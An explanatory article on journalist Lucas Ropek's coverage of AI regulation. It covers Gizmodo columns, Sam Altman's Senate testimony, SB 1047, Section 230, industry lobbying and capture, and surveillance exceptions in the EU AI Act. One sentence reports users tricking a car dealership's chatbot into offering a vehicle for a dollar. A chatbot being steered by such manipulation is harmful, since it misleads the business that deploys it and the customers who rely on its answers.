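# Lucas Ropek's reporting on AI regulation in the United States and the European Union

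## Who is Lucas Ropek, and how does he write about AI?

Lucas Ropek is a US-based technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency. He joined Gizmodo, a technology news and opinion website, in 2021, and now writes for TechCrunch, which reports mainly on start-ups and their investors. While he was at Gizmodo, governments first tried to write rules for products like ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. He covered the 2023 Senate hearing with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, California's AI safety bill SB 1047, and the police surveillance that the European Union's AI Act still allowed. He stated his opinions openly in this coverage, and many of them were hostile to the technology industry.

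### Career

Ropek began his career in newspapers. Gizmodo's *Lucas Ropek*, an old staff biography, lists a degree from Kenyon College and jobs at a Massachusetts daily and a California trade publication, but names neither publication. The trade publication is almost certainly Government Technology, which covers how American states and cities buy and use computer systems. Government Technology's *Lucas Ropek*, a short biography, also mentions newspaper work in New York.

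His subjects there came up again later. Techwire's *Lucas Ropek*, on a site about technology in California's government, lists stories on San Francisco's curbs on facial recognition by city agencies, the first in the country, and on a bill to keep the same software out of police body cameras. He followed the California Consumer Privacy Act through the months before it took effect in January 2020, while lawmakers were considering changes to it and businesses were seeking others. He also wrote about a new form of online disinformation and how little policymakers were doing about it. He reported on these subjects, and on how a legislature gradually narrows bills, some years before ChatGPT existed.

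According to his old biography, Ropek's beat at Gizmodo also included "dumb things Elon Musk has said", which gives a fair idea of the site's tone. An undated Gizmodo staff list names two staff reporters on technology news, Ropek and Matt Novak. Reporters on a desk that small have to write a lot of short items, and these made up most of his work.

Ropek presumably moved to TechCrunch in the autumn of 2025. Gizmodo now describes him as "previously" a staff writer, and his latest stories there cover events from about August 2025. Live Forever Club's *Lucas Ropek*, a third-party profile, calls him a TechCrunch staff writer and lists his article of 15 December 2025 about a $130 million investment in Chai Discovery, which uses AI to design drugs.

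### The weekly column

In August 2023 Gizmodo launched a weekly roundup called *AI This Week*. Ropek probably wrote the column and conducted the interview in the first edition, which credits the picture above the interview jointly to him and the interviewee's institute. That edition also has one-line headlines with jokes, a top story, a "Policy Watch" on regulation, and a question of the day. The top story, "Policy Watch" and interview all relate to the complaint that companies are deciding for themselves what AI may do because nobody in government has stopped them.

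The top story was about the video-meeting company Zoom, which had changed its terms of service in March to claim a broad licence over users' data, including for training AI. Hardly anyone noticed until a blogger pointed it out in August. The Markup (2023) traced the discovery to an article on the technology site Stack Diary and described the same criticism from users and privacy advocates. The columnist told the story in casual language ("the internet really spanked the company") and then made the broader point that firms that already hold huge stores of personal data now train AI on them and sell the result back to the people who supplied the data.

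The columnist mistakenly wrote that the new terms gave Zoom an "exclusive" right to the data, then quoted the licence itself, which was "non-exclusive" and so left users free to license the same material to others. This mistake does not answer the criticism of Zoom, because people were angry about the training. The column fairly reported Zoom's retreat, in which the company promised that it was not training AI on video calls and rewrote its terms to make this clear. Mozilla Foundation (2023) welcomed the clearer wording a few days later but still had questions about how Zoom obtained consent.

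Ropek opens the column by suggesting that AI may be turning "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting and selling personal data, into something worse. He put this idea to Katharine Trendacosta, policy director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who did not really agree. She doubted that Google could have access to much more than it already had, and said that "the problems with AI have nothing to do with AI". She blamed the lack of privacy and labour law. Ropek printed the disagreement, noted that Trendacosta had once worked for Gizmodo, and used her diagnosis to introduce the next part of the column.

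Policy Watch covered the lack of such a law. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign spending, had deadlocked in June over a petition to regulate deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or sound) in political advertisements, partly because some commissioners doubted that they had the authority. The advocacy group Public Citizen submitted a new petition arguing that they did, and the commission opened it to public comment. The column reported this procedure plainly and accurately. The columnist then suggested, with a "maybe" but no evidence, that Republican commissioners might be reluctant because their own party was using AI in advertisements. The column often mixes reporting and insinuation this closely, and readers have to distinguish them.

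The sharpest item, "A self-regulation scam", criticized the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had just set up to promote safety research and advise governments on the most capable AI systems. The columnist called the Forum's ideas watered down and self-serving and urged lawmakers to override them. He cited better examples in Britain, which was preparing a summit on AI, and the EU, whose AI Act he credited with "modest guardrails". A third item reported that news companies, including the Associated Press, had asked for AI rules to protect their content. Here he did show some suspicion of his own trade, remarking that publishers were also seeking an advantage for themselves.

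For a lighter question of the day, Ropek used a Pew Research report on which jobs are most "exposed" to AI, and named barbers as the safest and web developers as among the least safe. He was too quick to treat exposure as the likelihood of automation, since AI may help a worker with a task without taking the job.

In the interview, Sarah Myers West described a remedy. She is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for regulation of the industry. That week she and others had released a plan called "Zero Trust", named after the computer security principle that a network should keep checking every user and device. The plan would require AI companies to show continually, starting before wide commercial release, that their systems do no harm. It would ban some uses outright, including social scoring, predictive policing, and emotion recognition, which Myers West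 called pseudo-scientific. She gave two examples from workplaces. Cameras that watch delivery drivers' faces for signs of sleepiness end up measuring productivity, and call centre software monitors employees' tone of voice and suggests how they should speak. She wanted agencies to begin by enforcing existing laws.

Ropek's questions were friendly, and one of them treated it as settled fact that lobbying by the technology industry was the reason America had no federal privacy law. He asked her whether AI would go any differently. She replied that she understood the cynicism, but pointed to a joint letter from enforcement agencies as grounds for some hope. The column works well as persuasion, because it presents a grievance, a cause and a remedy, and quotes two informed people in support. But it leaves out one side of the policy dispute, since it includes no response to the word "scam" from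 the four companies behind the Forum.

### Regulatory capture

The charge against the Forum is a complaint about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them so that the rules serve the companies more than the public. Capture doesn't require bribery. Lawmakers often know little about a new technology that the companies know well, so the companies end up supplying the definitions, the thresholds and sometimes the draft text. The resulting rule may be too weak to change anything, or so demanding that a rich company can afford to follow it but a small competitor can't. A company's call for regulation of its own industry therefore doesn't settle whose interest the regulation would serve.

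Congress drew the same suspicion through 2023. When Senator Chuck Schumer invited technology executives, including Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, to a closed-door forum on AI, critics compared it to letting "the fox design the henhouse", according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. Schumer answered that people from civil rights, labour and the arts were in the room too. After nine such forums, Myers West and her co-director Amba Kak told Fortune (2024) that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and that industry had dominated the process and gained from it.

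These are two different accusations, because stalling leaves companies with no new rule, while capture in the strict sense leaves them with a rule they like. A guest list proves neither, since a legislator who wants to regulate a complicated product has good reason to question the people who make it. Showing capture would require a provision that the companies sought and obtained, and a reason to think that it hurt the public. In August 2023 the Forum was a week old and no government had adopted anything from it, so the column's "scam" was a prediction about the companies' motives, backed by the record of Silicon Valley's earlier promises to police itself. That record is some evidence for the prediction, but it can't show what is wrong with any particular safety proposal.

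### Future catastrophe and present harms

The argument about capture is connected to a second one, about which dangers of AI deserve a law. One camp worries mainly about future systems that people could not control. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In May over 350 people, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gizmodo's *The experts tell us to be scared* presented this, with some scorn, as executives begging for protection from their own work. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) labelled the camp "the Doomsayers", but added that "these people are serious, and they mean the words they use".

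The other camp starts with what AI already does to people. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed disinformation, bias, plagiarism and copyright among the obvious effects and contrasted them with "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities". Surveillance and labour also belong on the list, and Ropek's choice of stories puts him close to this camp. In 2023 he wrote for Gizmodo about the low-paid workers who label data for ChatGPT and about the automation of journalism. By early 2024, according to a later Gizmodo list, he had moved on to disinformation, basic income as protection against job losses, and the Pentagon's use of automation to choose airstrike targets.

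Myers West told him in the interview that Hollywood's stories of AI as an existential threat are "in many ways, a distraction" from how the technology affects people now. The argument depends on attention being limited: if a Senate committee spends an afternoon on a machine that might one day escape human control, it has less time to discuss cameras in delivery vans. Some suspect that companies prefer to talk about future machines because rules for them cost the companies nothing this year.

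Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the pause letter, had given Gizmodo a version of a good reply that spring. He said that threats to democracy and weaponised disinformation already applied to GPT-4, and that the more worrying dangers could come from the next generation of tools. On his view, the two sets of harms come from the same technology at different stages, and one person can worry about both. People who doubt the extinction risk are also not all hostile to the industry. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms* (2023) quotes Myers West, who found much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", alongside Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". If fear of catastrophe were simply a convenient story for big AI companies, one would not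 expect a senior scientist at one of the biggest to dismiss it.

What remains between the camps is partly a question of fact: how capable will these systems become, and how soon?

### Doubts about what AI can do

Two articles listed under Ropek's name are relevant to that question, and they seem at first to suggest opposite answers. Gizmodo's *7 Times Smart People Said AI Would Spin Out of Control*, published in April 2023, is a collection of warnings. Its standfirst, the short summary under the headline that is often written by an editor, asks whether we should "uh, maybe heed those warnings?" The introduction contrasts companies hurrying to make money with academics and industry experts who urge caution. It asks whether the fear is hype or whether "the critics maybe have a point", and tells readers to decide for themselves.

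*AI's World-Ending Capabilities Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published by Gizmodo in December 2023, is openly skeptical of AI's abilities. Its subheading reads "the technology just isn't all that advanced", and its introduction adds that AI will not threaten humanity "anytime soon" and that existing products fail at their limited jobs about half the time.

The two don't contradict each other, because the first only asks a question, which the second answers with a no eight months later. One can also reject the prophecy of doom and still want regulation, and the August column called for a good deal of it. It is unclear how much of the December answer is Ropek's own, since the article is a roundup by several writers and its introduction is unsigned. He signed two of the items. One describes how users tricked a California car dealership's chatbot into offering a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for a dollar,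 and says most AI programs can be fooled this way. The other reports that a dataset used to train popular image generators contained thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse. The chatbot item supports the modest claim that chatbots were unreliable and companies were using them too early. The dataset item concerns a serious harm from systems that worked well enough to be popular, rather than any weakness in them.

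Other items in the roundup also undercut its introduction. Ropek's colleague Maxwell Zeff reported that the new version of the image generator Midjourney had wowed users with its realism, and an unsigned item described an AI music tool as impressive, though not something the public would be eager for. Even if every AI product had failed that week in December 2023, that would have been poor evidence of how well their successors would work.

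Those successors have made the claim out of date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. On mostly software tasks, that length was about one hour for the best models in early 2025, and it has since grown several times over. The measure does not show whether AI threatens humanity, and models still fail half the tasks of that length, so the complaint about reliability remains partly valid. "Not all that advanced" was a defensible description of a car dealer's chatbot in 2023, but in less than three years it stopped being a good reason for lawmakers to set the larger warnings aside.

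## How did he read the fights over AI rules in Washington and California?

### The Altman hearing

Sam Altman gave Congress one of the larger warnings on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of current AI. According to Axios' *AI leaders* (2023), he wanted independent audits, tests of potentially dangerous models before release, and a new agency to license "any effort above a certain threshold of capabilities". Axios thought this might be the first time the leaders of a new technology had practically begged the government to regulate them.

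Gizmodo doubted Sam Altman's motives. Its pieces on the hearing are unsigned, so they show the site's attitude and can't be taken as Ropek's own opinion. *Sam Altman, the Creator of ChatGPT, Asks Congress to Please Regulate AI* remarked that Altman welcomed rules for himself "and maybe more importantly, his competitors". A slide from later that year, *Congress gives Sam Altman a big kiss*, alleged regulatory capture, saying that costly rules would keep newcomers out of the market. It accused regulators of having "bought into the grift" and recalled that senators had asked Altman whether he would like to run the new agency.

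OpenAI could have afforded a licence more easily than most companies. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A law requiring such tests would have added less work for OpenAI, which was already doing most of it, than for newcomers that might not have planned to.

Altman had partly answered this in his testimony. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces his opening statement, in which he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" only for models above a threshold of capabilities, so a small firm with a modest model would need no licence. Gizmodo's own summary also reports that he urged lawmakers to concentrate on large companies and avoid stifling smaller start-ups, which seems inconsistent with an aim of burdening them.

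The answer isn't complete, because a threshold protects small firms only while their models stay weak. The rivals that mattered most to OpenAI were the ones about to catch up with it, and they would have come under the licensing agency at that point. Sarah Myers West has the opposite worry. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she said that OpenAI always attaches a qualifier to its calls for regulation, such as a threshold, and so leaves out the products it already sells. A threshold near the best current models may hold back the companies just behind OpenAI, but with one far above those models, OpenAI gets credit for supporting a rule that doesn't yet apply to anyone. In his opening statement, Altman did not say where the threshold should be.

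The companies testifying also wanted different things. Montgomery asked Congress for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses most dangerous to people. Under her plan, a company would assess the effects of a risky product, but nobody would need a licence to build a model.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he faced largely friendly lawmakers and warned them against ill-considered rules that would slow American companies. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urged a hands-off approach. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*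 reports that he called requiring government approval before release "disastrous", although a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation two years earlier. In a summary quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, on the blog thezvi, the word applies to a milder requirement, that developers vet their own systems before release. On either account, he was now rejecting a legal duty of the kind he had once proposed. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, he said he didn't think they were needed, though they could be helpful.

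This reversal counts against the theory that Altman wanted licences in order to keep rivals out, because OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023 and so had more reason to want such a barrier. But the reversal also makes it hard to treat the 2023 proposals as a firm conviction, since the models had become more powerful and the danger he had described had not gone away. Senators wanted to hear about safety in 2023 and about beating China in 2025, and both times Altman told them something close to what they wanted. He may have been an opportunist, or he may have honestly concluded that a slow approval process would let China take the lead, and we can't tell which from his testimony. A company's conduct when a bill is close to passing is better evidence than its chief executive's support for a law that nobody has drafted, and even in 2023 OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels to soften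 the EU AI Act.

### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. It required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. It also directed agencies to write testing standards and guidance on labelling AI-made content.

It isn't certain who wrote Gizmodo's explainer on the order, but Ropek gave his opinion of it in passing that December. His *AI This Week* column, published as Gizmodo's *Should Section 230 Protect AI Companies From Being Sued Out of Existence?*, called the order "light-touch" and said that the government had otherwise "predictably decided to just let tech companies do whatever they want". (The copy on Gizmodo's site names no author, but the column's standfirst appears on Ropek's author page.)

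"Light-touch" was fair. Axios (2023) pointed out that the order contained no licensing requirements and did not make companies disclose where their training data came from, and called Biden's approach "more carrot than stick". "Whatever they want" was an exaggeration, since the order made the biggest developers report to the government for the first time. But those duties lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) notes that he signed his own order on AI within the week. Ropek had complained that Biden's order was too gentle, but he could have added that it was easy to undo and that only Congress could have made its duties last.

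### Immunity under Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In June 2023 the two senators who had led the Altman hearing, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to make clear that the shield does not cover generative AI, Axios' *First look* (2023) reported. Hawley's office wrote in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* that AI companies would lose immunity in lawsuits and prosecutions "involving the use or provision of generative AI", and that people harmed by a model could sue in state or federal court.

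The December column discussed the bill because of rumours that the Senate might fast-track it. Ropek began by asking whether Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had complained that ChatGPT falsely accused him of sexual harassment, could sue OpenAI. The law protects a service that hosts other people's words, but not one that creates or develops the content, even "in part". Matt Perault of the University of North Carolina told Ropek that a product whose whole purpose is to generate content would probably lose the protection, at least in some circumstances. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought it would depend on the facts, since a company could hardly deny its part in a falsehood that its chatbot had made up, but an answer that looked like a page of search results might still be protected. For the other side, Ropek cited an essay by the lawyer Jess Miers, who argued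 that courts had already protected search engines and autocomplete and could treat ChatGPT the same way.

This is much more careful than the August column. Ropek doesn't portray anyone as running a scam, and he lets three people who know the law disagree. He concludes, following Perault, that judges will probably deal with the question before Congress does, and that the bill is unlikely to settle it.

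That forecast has held up so far. *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, records that he asked the Senate on 13 December, a few days after the column, to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and that one did. An earlier Gizmodo report described the first libel suit against OpenAI, which a Georgia radio host had filed that June over false text from ChatGPT. In 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, which left Ropek's question about Section 230 unanswered. The same Gizmodo report quotes the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, who was not sure the bill was necessary. The two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 had said that it didn't cover generative AI, and no court had yet tested the point.

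Both industry and civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the signatories of a letter against it. They include Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose policy director Ropek had interviewed in August. The letter, which the R Street Institute (2023) also signed, called the bill sweeping and a threat to freedom of expression. That concern is serious, because a company that anyone can sue over any answer has reason to make its chatbot refuse lawful questions about real people. The letter came out too late for Ropek's column, but it shows that a technology company and a civil liberties group can oppose the same bill for different reasons.

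### SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to enacting the kind of safety rule Altman had discussed with the Senate. SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1, the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16, and the Senate approved the changes 30–9. No article on SB 1047 under Ropek's name is available, so this section uses the bill only to test what he and Gizmodo suspected about lobbying.

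Most of the biggest developers fought SB 1047, although they had a reason to like a bill that left small developers alone if they wanted costly rules to keep rivals out. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI warned that businesses might leave California, and that the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi also urged a veto. OpenAI also argued that such rules should come from the federal government. That argument was consistent with Altman's first testimony but looks weaker after his second.

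The bill's supporters campaigned too. In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee names three advocacy groups as co-sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and reports support from labour organizations and many technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes a letter supporting the bill from more than 125 people in the entertainment industry. Chamber of Progress replied with an AI-generated rock song asking the governor to "veto the chains that hold us down".

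Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that some opponents had misdescribed how confident a developer must be that its model was safe, what counted as perjury, how far the "kill switch" requirement reached and which developers the bill covered. The kill switch requirement, for example, applied to copies of a model that the developer still controlled, not to every downloaded copy.

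The critics had a better case than these errors suggest. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot control what strangers later do with it, and might stop publishing if it feared a lawsuit over their conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different argument when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In a letter quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller specialized ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". This is a sound objection to using cost as a measure of risk, but a strange reason to have no rule at all. Covering smaller models would have extended the bill to the start-ups that the $100 million threshold exempted, and Newsom also worried in the letter about curtailing innovation.

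A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who speak up, but it drops the audits and the shutdown requirement. Encode, a successor to one of SB 1047's co-sponsors, describes its lawyer Nathan Calvin as a central figure behind the new law. California got a law despite industry pressure, but the companies' duties are lighter than those the legislature had voted for in 2024.

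### The Trump White House

Ropek returned to government leniency in August 2025 with Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Has Dropped a Third of All Investigations Into Big Tech*, which covers law enforcement against technology companies in general rather than AI rules. He reported on a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which had counted at least 142 federal investigations and enforcement actions against at least 104 technology companies at the start of Trump's second term. By August the government had withdrawn 38 of these and halted nine. The companies that benefited included Meta, PayPal, Tesla and several cryptocurrency firms.

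The article suggests that money bought this. Ropek wrote that "gargantuan gobs of cash" from technology firms and their executives had helped Trump win, and cited Public Citizen's figure of about $1.2 billion in political contributions since the start of 2024. He was fairer than in the 2023 column on the Frontier Model Forum. He included Public Citizen's caution that an investigation doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, or that a different administration would have brought a case, and Gizmodo asked the administration for comment.

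The figures show that money and leniency went together, but two details in the article make the link less direct. Nearly half the money came from Musk, whose companies faced at least 19 sets of allegations, and many of those cases were still unresolved after he fell out with the president. The administration had also dropped or halted actions against 165 corporations, most of them outside technology. Public Citizen's study, *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, cites an order from Trump's first day that told the attorney general to review federal agencies' enforcement work. An administration that distrusts enforcement would drop many of these cases without a donation. But Public Citizen's Rick Claypool, whom Ropek quotes, said that many of the abandoned cases had begun under Trump's first administration, so it is harder to explain dropping them as a purge of Biden's work.

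Silicon Valley did not win everywhere, either. In *Big Tech's Lobbying Blitz*, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, credits Trump's appointees with continuing the antitrust cases against Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta.

On AI, later events mostly went the way Ropek would have expected. In December 2025 the White House was promoting "One Rulebook for AI", a plan to override state laws such as California's. Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, wrote that the administration used China as a reason to avoid regulation until the companies wanted to sell to China. In June 2026 Trump's advisers nearly gave him a stricter order to sign, with federal oversight of new models before their release. According to CyberWire's podcast *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026), supporters of deregulation in his camp pushed back, the White House cancelled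 the signing within a week of the planned date, and a much weaker order followed. The podcast traces the pressure to people around the president but doesn't show that companies asked for it.

### What experts say about industry influence

Ropek takes a fairly consistent view across these pieces that technology companies lobby mainly to avoid rules. That differs from the argument in Gizmodo's unsigned pieces on Altman, in which a company seeks rules that will hurt its rivals.

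Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, offer a way to compare the fights in Washington and California. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy specialists from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They also count weak rules, or a lack of rules, as regulatory capture if industry influence led to that outcome and the public is worse off.

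Most of the interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Wei and colleagues contrast this with the usual public argument about big companies seeking strict rules. The experts' view is closer to Ropek's than to Gizmodo's theory about Altman, and the fight over SB 1047 later that year supports it. But most of the experts also did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. Ropek went further than they did with his phrase "whatever they want", published only weeks before the interviews.

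The experts also had a broader idea of influence than his article about donations suggests. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence over academics came up in ten, information management in nine, and policymakers' deference to high-status people and influence over the media in seven each. Donations are not among these leading channels. The senators who praised Altman and asked whether he would run their agency showed this kind of deference, and it cost OpenAI nothing. Technology reporters can themselves be targets of media influence, though Ropek's open hostility probably protected him from its most obvious form.

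These counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel and don't measure its effect on policy. The sample is small, the researchers recruited it partly by referral, and company employees might have described the same meetings as giving officials expertise they lacked. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including statements by the investor Marc Andreessen and by Yann LeCun of Meta, both of whom had an interest in fewer rules. An accusation of capture can itself be lobbying if the person making it wants to stop a safety law. An unsigned Gizmodo Australia roundup from November 2023 had mocked Andreessen's firm for telling the US Copyright Office that new regulation could "kill" the AI industry.

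The interviews took place before SB 1047 failed and before Trump returned to office, and the companies have since put more money into politics. *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (Public Citizen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a fund supporting Trump. OpenAI itself spent $1.02 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman*. Some researchers have also become blunter. The subtitle of *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) refers to "industry interference and government complicity".

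Amba Kak, Myers West's co-director, thinks the companies' tactics are changing as well. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, she said the public now distrusts AI so much that chief executives can no longer oppose every rule, and that their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". If she is right, Ropek's view and Gizmodo's could both be true of the same company, which would fight a rule while it had a chance of stopping it, then try to write the rule itself.

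## What did he think the EU AI Act left out?

Writing about Europe, Ropek blamed governments more than companies. On 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks, negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission agreed on the EU AI Act, the union's general law on AI. The following week Gizmodo ran a column headed *It Sure Looks Like Governments Want to Let AI Surveillance Run Wild*. Ropek very probably wrote it. Gizmodo's Australian copy has no byline, but his Gizmodo author page has a matching subheading about critics who see "a big loophole for developers of the worst kinds of police tech".

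He first praised the law, which would ban social scoring and emotion recognition at work and in schools, and make companies disclose when AI had generated their media. He then described two gaps: police could still use live facial recognition in some cases, and European companies could still sell abroad the surveillance systems that the EU was banning at home. He ended by asking why leaders who talk so much about AI safety had not made such uses "a first priority for regulators".

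### Banned and high-risk systems

Ropek's column gets the Act's categories wrong by saying that the law would bar "high-risk" systems, such as social scoring. The European Commission's website lists four levels of risk under the Act. Social scoring is in the top level, which is prohibited. High-risk systems are in the second, and companies may sell those that meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Examples include software that sorts job applications or helps police evaluate evidence. Below these, the main requirement for chatbots and deepfakes is to tell people that AI is involved, and the Act adds no rules for systems such as spam filters.

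This mistake hid some of the best evidence for his own argument. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere, so police and border guards may use it. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by a European network of digital rights groups, called police and border uses the most harmful. Predictive policing also largely survived. The Act forbids software that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime, but allows software that helps a human assess someone's part in a crime from objective facts. A reader who believed the EU was banning "high-risk" AI would have expected most of these police systems to disappear.

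### Live facial recognition

Ropek's main objection concerned remote biometric identification, or identifying people from a distance by their faces or bodies. He quoted the Parliament's press release, which described "narrow exceptions" for the police, and wrote that officers could use live facial recognition against a terrorist threat or to find someone suspected of a crime.

The final law is tighter than that. Article 5, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids police to use real-time identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. The third is to find someone suspected of an offence on a set list that carries a maximum sentence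 of at least four years. The column left out the search for victims, which most people would find the easiest purpose to accept.

Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority, which must limit the search by time, place and person. In an emergency they may start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if refused, they must stop and delete everything. Police can't use the system at all until their own country passes a law allowing it, so the full ban remains in any country that doesn't. Ropek quoted Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International as saying that the bloc had approved "dystopian digital surveillance in the 27 EU Member States", which went too far because the Act leaves the decision to each state.

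The conditions don't fully answer the objection, though. To find one suspect in a railway station, a camera has to scan the face of everybody who walks through it, even if a judge's order names only one person. The law professor Douwe Korff also found the supervision weak. He pointed out in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* that police need not notify the supervising authorities when they apply for approval, so they may give notice only after using the system. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Ropek that the exceptions made the bans "look like Swiss cheese". He added that much would depend on technical details and enforcement, and this caution has proved more justified than Hakobyan's certainty.

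Ropek also quoted Damini Satija, head of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, who warned that governments have often used "national security exemptions" to build expansive surveillance systems. He put her remark straight after the police exceptions, as if it were about them, but it concerns the Act's separate and much wider exclusion for national security. Investigate Europe (2025), a team of investigative journalists, reported that a state which invokes national security escapes the Act's limits on public surveillance, including the approval and registration requirements, as do private companies working for it. Its reporters concluded that police could use this exclusion to watch a climate protest.

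Lawyers disagree about how broad the AI Act's national security exception is in practice. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam told Investigate Europe that the EU's highest court reads national security narrowly, makes states justify the claim, and keeps private companies under EU law. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, said that an exception in the AI Act doesn't make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect people. But Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, said that oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

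### Facial recognition after the event

Ropek called the agreement "a done deal", though he added that the fine print might still shift slightly. The rules on police facial recognition, which he had written about, did shift. Police can also run recorded footage through facial recognition after a crime, and EDRi understood the deal to limit this to suspects of serious crime. Svenja Hahn, a liberal German member of the European Parliament, said the governments' written text was looser by 22 December. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* reports her complaint that police could now search recordings without a court's approval, contrary to what the negotiators had agreed. Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* also reported that the limits negotiators had announced were weakened late in the process.

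Hahn was partly right about the law as adopted. Under Article 26, police who search recordings for a known suspect must ask a judge or another authority for approval within 48 hours, but they need no approval to initially identify a possible suspect. The law no longer limits these searches to serious crime. The European Commission's example of a high-risk biometric system, which the Act permits, is one that identifies a shoplifter after the theft.

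### Exports

The column was right about exports. Article 5 forbids companies from placing most of the prohibited systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, and the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) interprets "the market" as the EU market. The Act therefore doesn't stop a European company from selling a social scoring system to a foreign government for use in its own country. Hakobyan called this "a flagrant double-standard". Ropek added Amnesty's examples of European companies that had sold surveillance products to China, for use against the Uyghurs, and to Israel, for use against Palestinians.

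The double standard is a little different for live facial recognition. The Act bans only its *use* by police, so a company may sell the equipment both inside and outside the EU. The protection for people being filmed depends on where they are, because a foreign police force has to meet only its own government's conditions. The EU's separate export rules can require a licence for some surveillance technology, but they work case by case and fall well short of the ban that Amnesty wanted.

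### The governments' case

Ropek quoted nobody who defended the exceptions. In *Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, Amnesty International calls for an outright ban on facial recognition for identification, including its development and sale. The EFF supports bans on government use. Groups with these positions would have objected to any exception, however narrow.

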